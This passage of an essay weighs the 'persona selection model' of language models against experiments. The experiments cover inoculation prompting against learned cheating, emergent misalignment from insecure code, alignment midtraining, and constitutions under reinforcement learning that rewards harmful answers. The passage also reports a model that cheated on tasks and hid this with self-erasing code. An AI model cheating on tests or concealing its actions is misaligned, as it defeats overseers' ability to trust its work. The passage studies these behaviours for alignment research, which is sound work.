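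A persona supporter can reply that the extra weights temporarily gave the model a bad character, which made the bad answers unsurprising. But the method also worked when the unwanted trait was the ability to write in a cipher, which has little to do with character. The model learned French from enciphered French answers without reliably learning the cipher. Both cases fit the explanation that training adds less of a trait when the model already has it.

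Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a version of that explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. They hypothesised that prompts which bring out more of a behaviour before training protect better against learning it. In four of five cases, all with supervised fine-tuning, the correlation between the two was 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, with the base model Qwen 2, none of the prompts brought out any cheating on coding tests. Wichers and colleagues think this is because a base model doesn't follow instructions. That explains why the prompts brought out no cheating before training, but not why they still reduced it afterwards. Perhaps the model learned to follow the prompts early in training, which researchers could check by repeating the measurement after the first few hundred examples.

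The project's explanation has also changed. In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a project member wrote that the instruction was originally supposed to work by making the reinforced behaviour count as obedience. The member now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. Because this theory was revised after a result, it needs to be tested on new data.

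Tan and colleagues ran a test in which failure would have been clearer. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that "Alice" answers in capital letters and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters, under the prompt "You are Alice." or "You are Bob." If a prompt works through what the model has learned to expect from it, "You are Bob." should protect against learning to answer in Spanish, and "You are Alice." against learning to answer in capitals. Both prompts had an effect in the predicted direction, but only Bob's was about as strong as a direct instruction's, so a prediction of equal strength would have failed for Alice.

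Dubiński and colleagues found another problem with the school-play explanation. They also trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, and these copies gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." In the experiment with Hitler's biography, the training prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and even an instruction never to adopt one sometimes made the model take on the Hitler persona. A child who had learned only to act wouldn't start bullying when told not to play a bully. The models seem to have learned the bad character and tied it to cues that resemble the training prompt.

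Claims that two treatments work equally well can also be precise. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference lies within a stated margin. Inoculation prompting worked equally well, to within 3 percentage points, on an ordinary model and on models whose pretraining was meant to improve their alignment.

### Do descriptions of AI survive later training?

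Under the persona account, training text about AIs should influence the character a model plays. *The persona selection model* recommends adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, and cites an earlier study in which descriptions of good or bad AIs made assistants behave better or worse.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of this on a model the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well, another on 230,000 in which they choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without safety training.

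A supporter of the persona account would presumably have predicted that the copy with good role models would behave best and the copy with bad ones worst. The copies did rank in that order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On most tests in ordinary chat, however, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the copy given neither. In one chat test, the copy with bad role models behaved better than the copy with good ones. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

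OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learned good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. This is an assumption added after the result, but researchers can test it. If salience explains the result, documents that discuss alignment without showing any AI's choices should help just as much.

A persona supporter could say instead that the later training provided much more evidence about the Assistant than the documents did. PSM allows this, but it doesn't specify how much a document counts compared with an episode of reinforcement learning, so it is compatible with the effect either surviving or disappearing. The experiment also had only one run per condition, so the small differences may come from the random seed.

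*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites mixed earlier results on whether the effects of training survive later training. In one, the effects of training on documents about a constitution (a written statement of a model's values and rules) survived later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. In another, a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning erased the effects of midtraining.

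In another experiment, they kept the rules the same and changed the reasons for them. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, using documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One constitution gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third based the other rules on American interests. The models given reasons did learn them, since they cited the right ones when asked to explain a choice.

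The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through, models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without one, but by the end the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted about as well, so that rule wasn't what slowed the learning. The reasons also made little difference, which counts against any version of the persona account in which a character's reasons determine how well its principles hold up under pressure, though few supporters have committed to one.

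### Emotions or situations

Sometimes two hypotheses fit all the published results. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses such a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers had found directions in the model's activations that correspond to emotions. Activity along the "desperation" direction rose while the model was failing at a task and fell when the model found a way forward, even by cheating.

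One hypothesis is that the model has functional emotions, internal states that drive its behaviour somewhat as emotions drive ours. The other is that it represents its situation, for instance that its options are running out, and behaves as its training text would suggest. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction derived from stories about desperation would detect them too. Both hypotheses predict that activation along this direction rises when the model is stuck, and that steering along it changes the model's behaviour.

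Peiris looks for a case where the predictions differ. In some episodes the model hid what it had done, for example with code that erased itself. Anthropic's report analyses these episodes with sparse autoencoder features but doesn't give readings for the emotion directions. If concealment features are strongly active while the emotion directions stay flat, emotions aren't driving the concealment. If the emotion directions clearly track those features, Peiris would accept the emotional interpretation.

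A flat reading would count against functional emotions if their supporters had agreed beforehand that the 171 emotions Anthropic measured were enough. But the opposite reading would hardly count against the situation hypothesis, because people also write about concealment in emotional language. Peiris criticises the emotion hypothesis because it can attribute each kind of misbehaviour to a different emotion. The situation hypothesis is equally flexible, since one can always describe a situation in which the observed behaviour would be typical. Its supporters would need to list the situations in advance and say which emotional signals each should produce.

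Peiris also proposes checking the order of events. If features associated with cheating become active before desperation rises, desperation probably isn't what causes the cheating. Supporters of functional emotions would find that result harder to explain away.

### Is this too much to ask of a young theory?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe PSM as a mental model they have found useful. A supporter could fairly object that demanding exact rates at this stage will lead researchers to abandon good ideas before anyone has worked out their details. PSM doesn't imply that thrifty habits should reach 10% rather than 8%, so a failed prediction might refute only the supporter's guess.

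But a supporter who is unsure of the rate can still make a risky prediction. Suppose an account allows any rate from 0% to 100%, all equally likely. Every possible count of thrifty answers in 100 then has a probability of about 1%. An account that predicts exactly 10% gives a count of ten a probability of 13%, so that count would favor it over the vague account by 13 to 1. A count of 25 would favor the vague account by about 1,100 to 1. A supporter who doesn't want to risk that can predict a rate between 5% and 25%, with all rates in that range equally likely. A count of ten would still favor this prediction over the vague account by nearly 5 to 1.

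Predictions that give only the direction of a change are also worth making. If a rise and a fall are equally likely under a rival account, each correct prediction shifts the odds against that account by a factor of at most 2. Ten correct predictions about independent experiments would shift them by a factor of up to 1,024.

An account can also guide research without anyone counting the results as confirmation. The idea that models imitate the AIs they read about gave OpenAI a reason to try its midtraining documents. The idea implied no particular effect size, but developers still learned something about the method from the disappointing result. If the documents had worked, developers would have had a good reason to use them, but only weak support for PSM.
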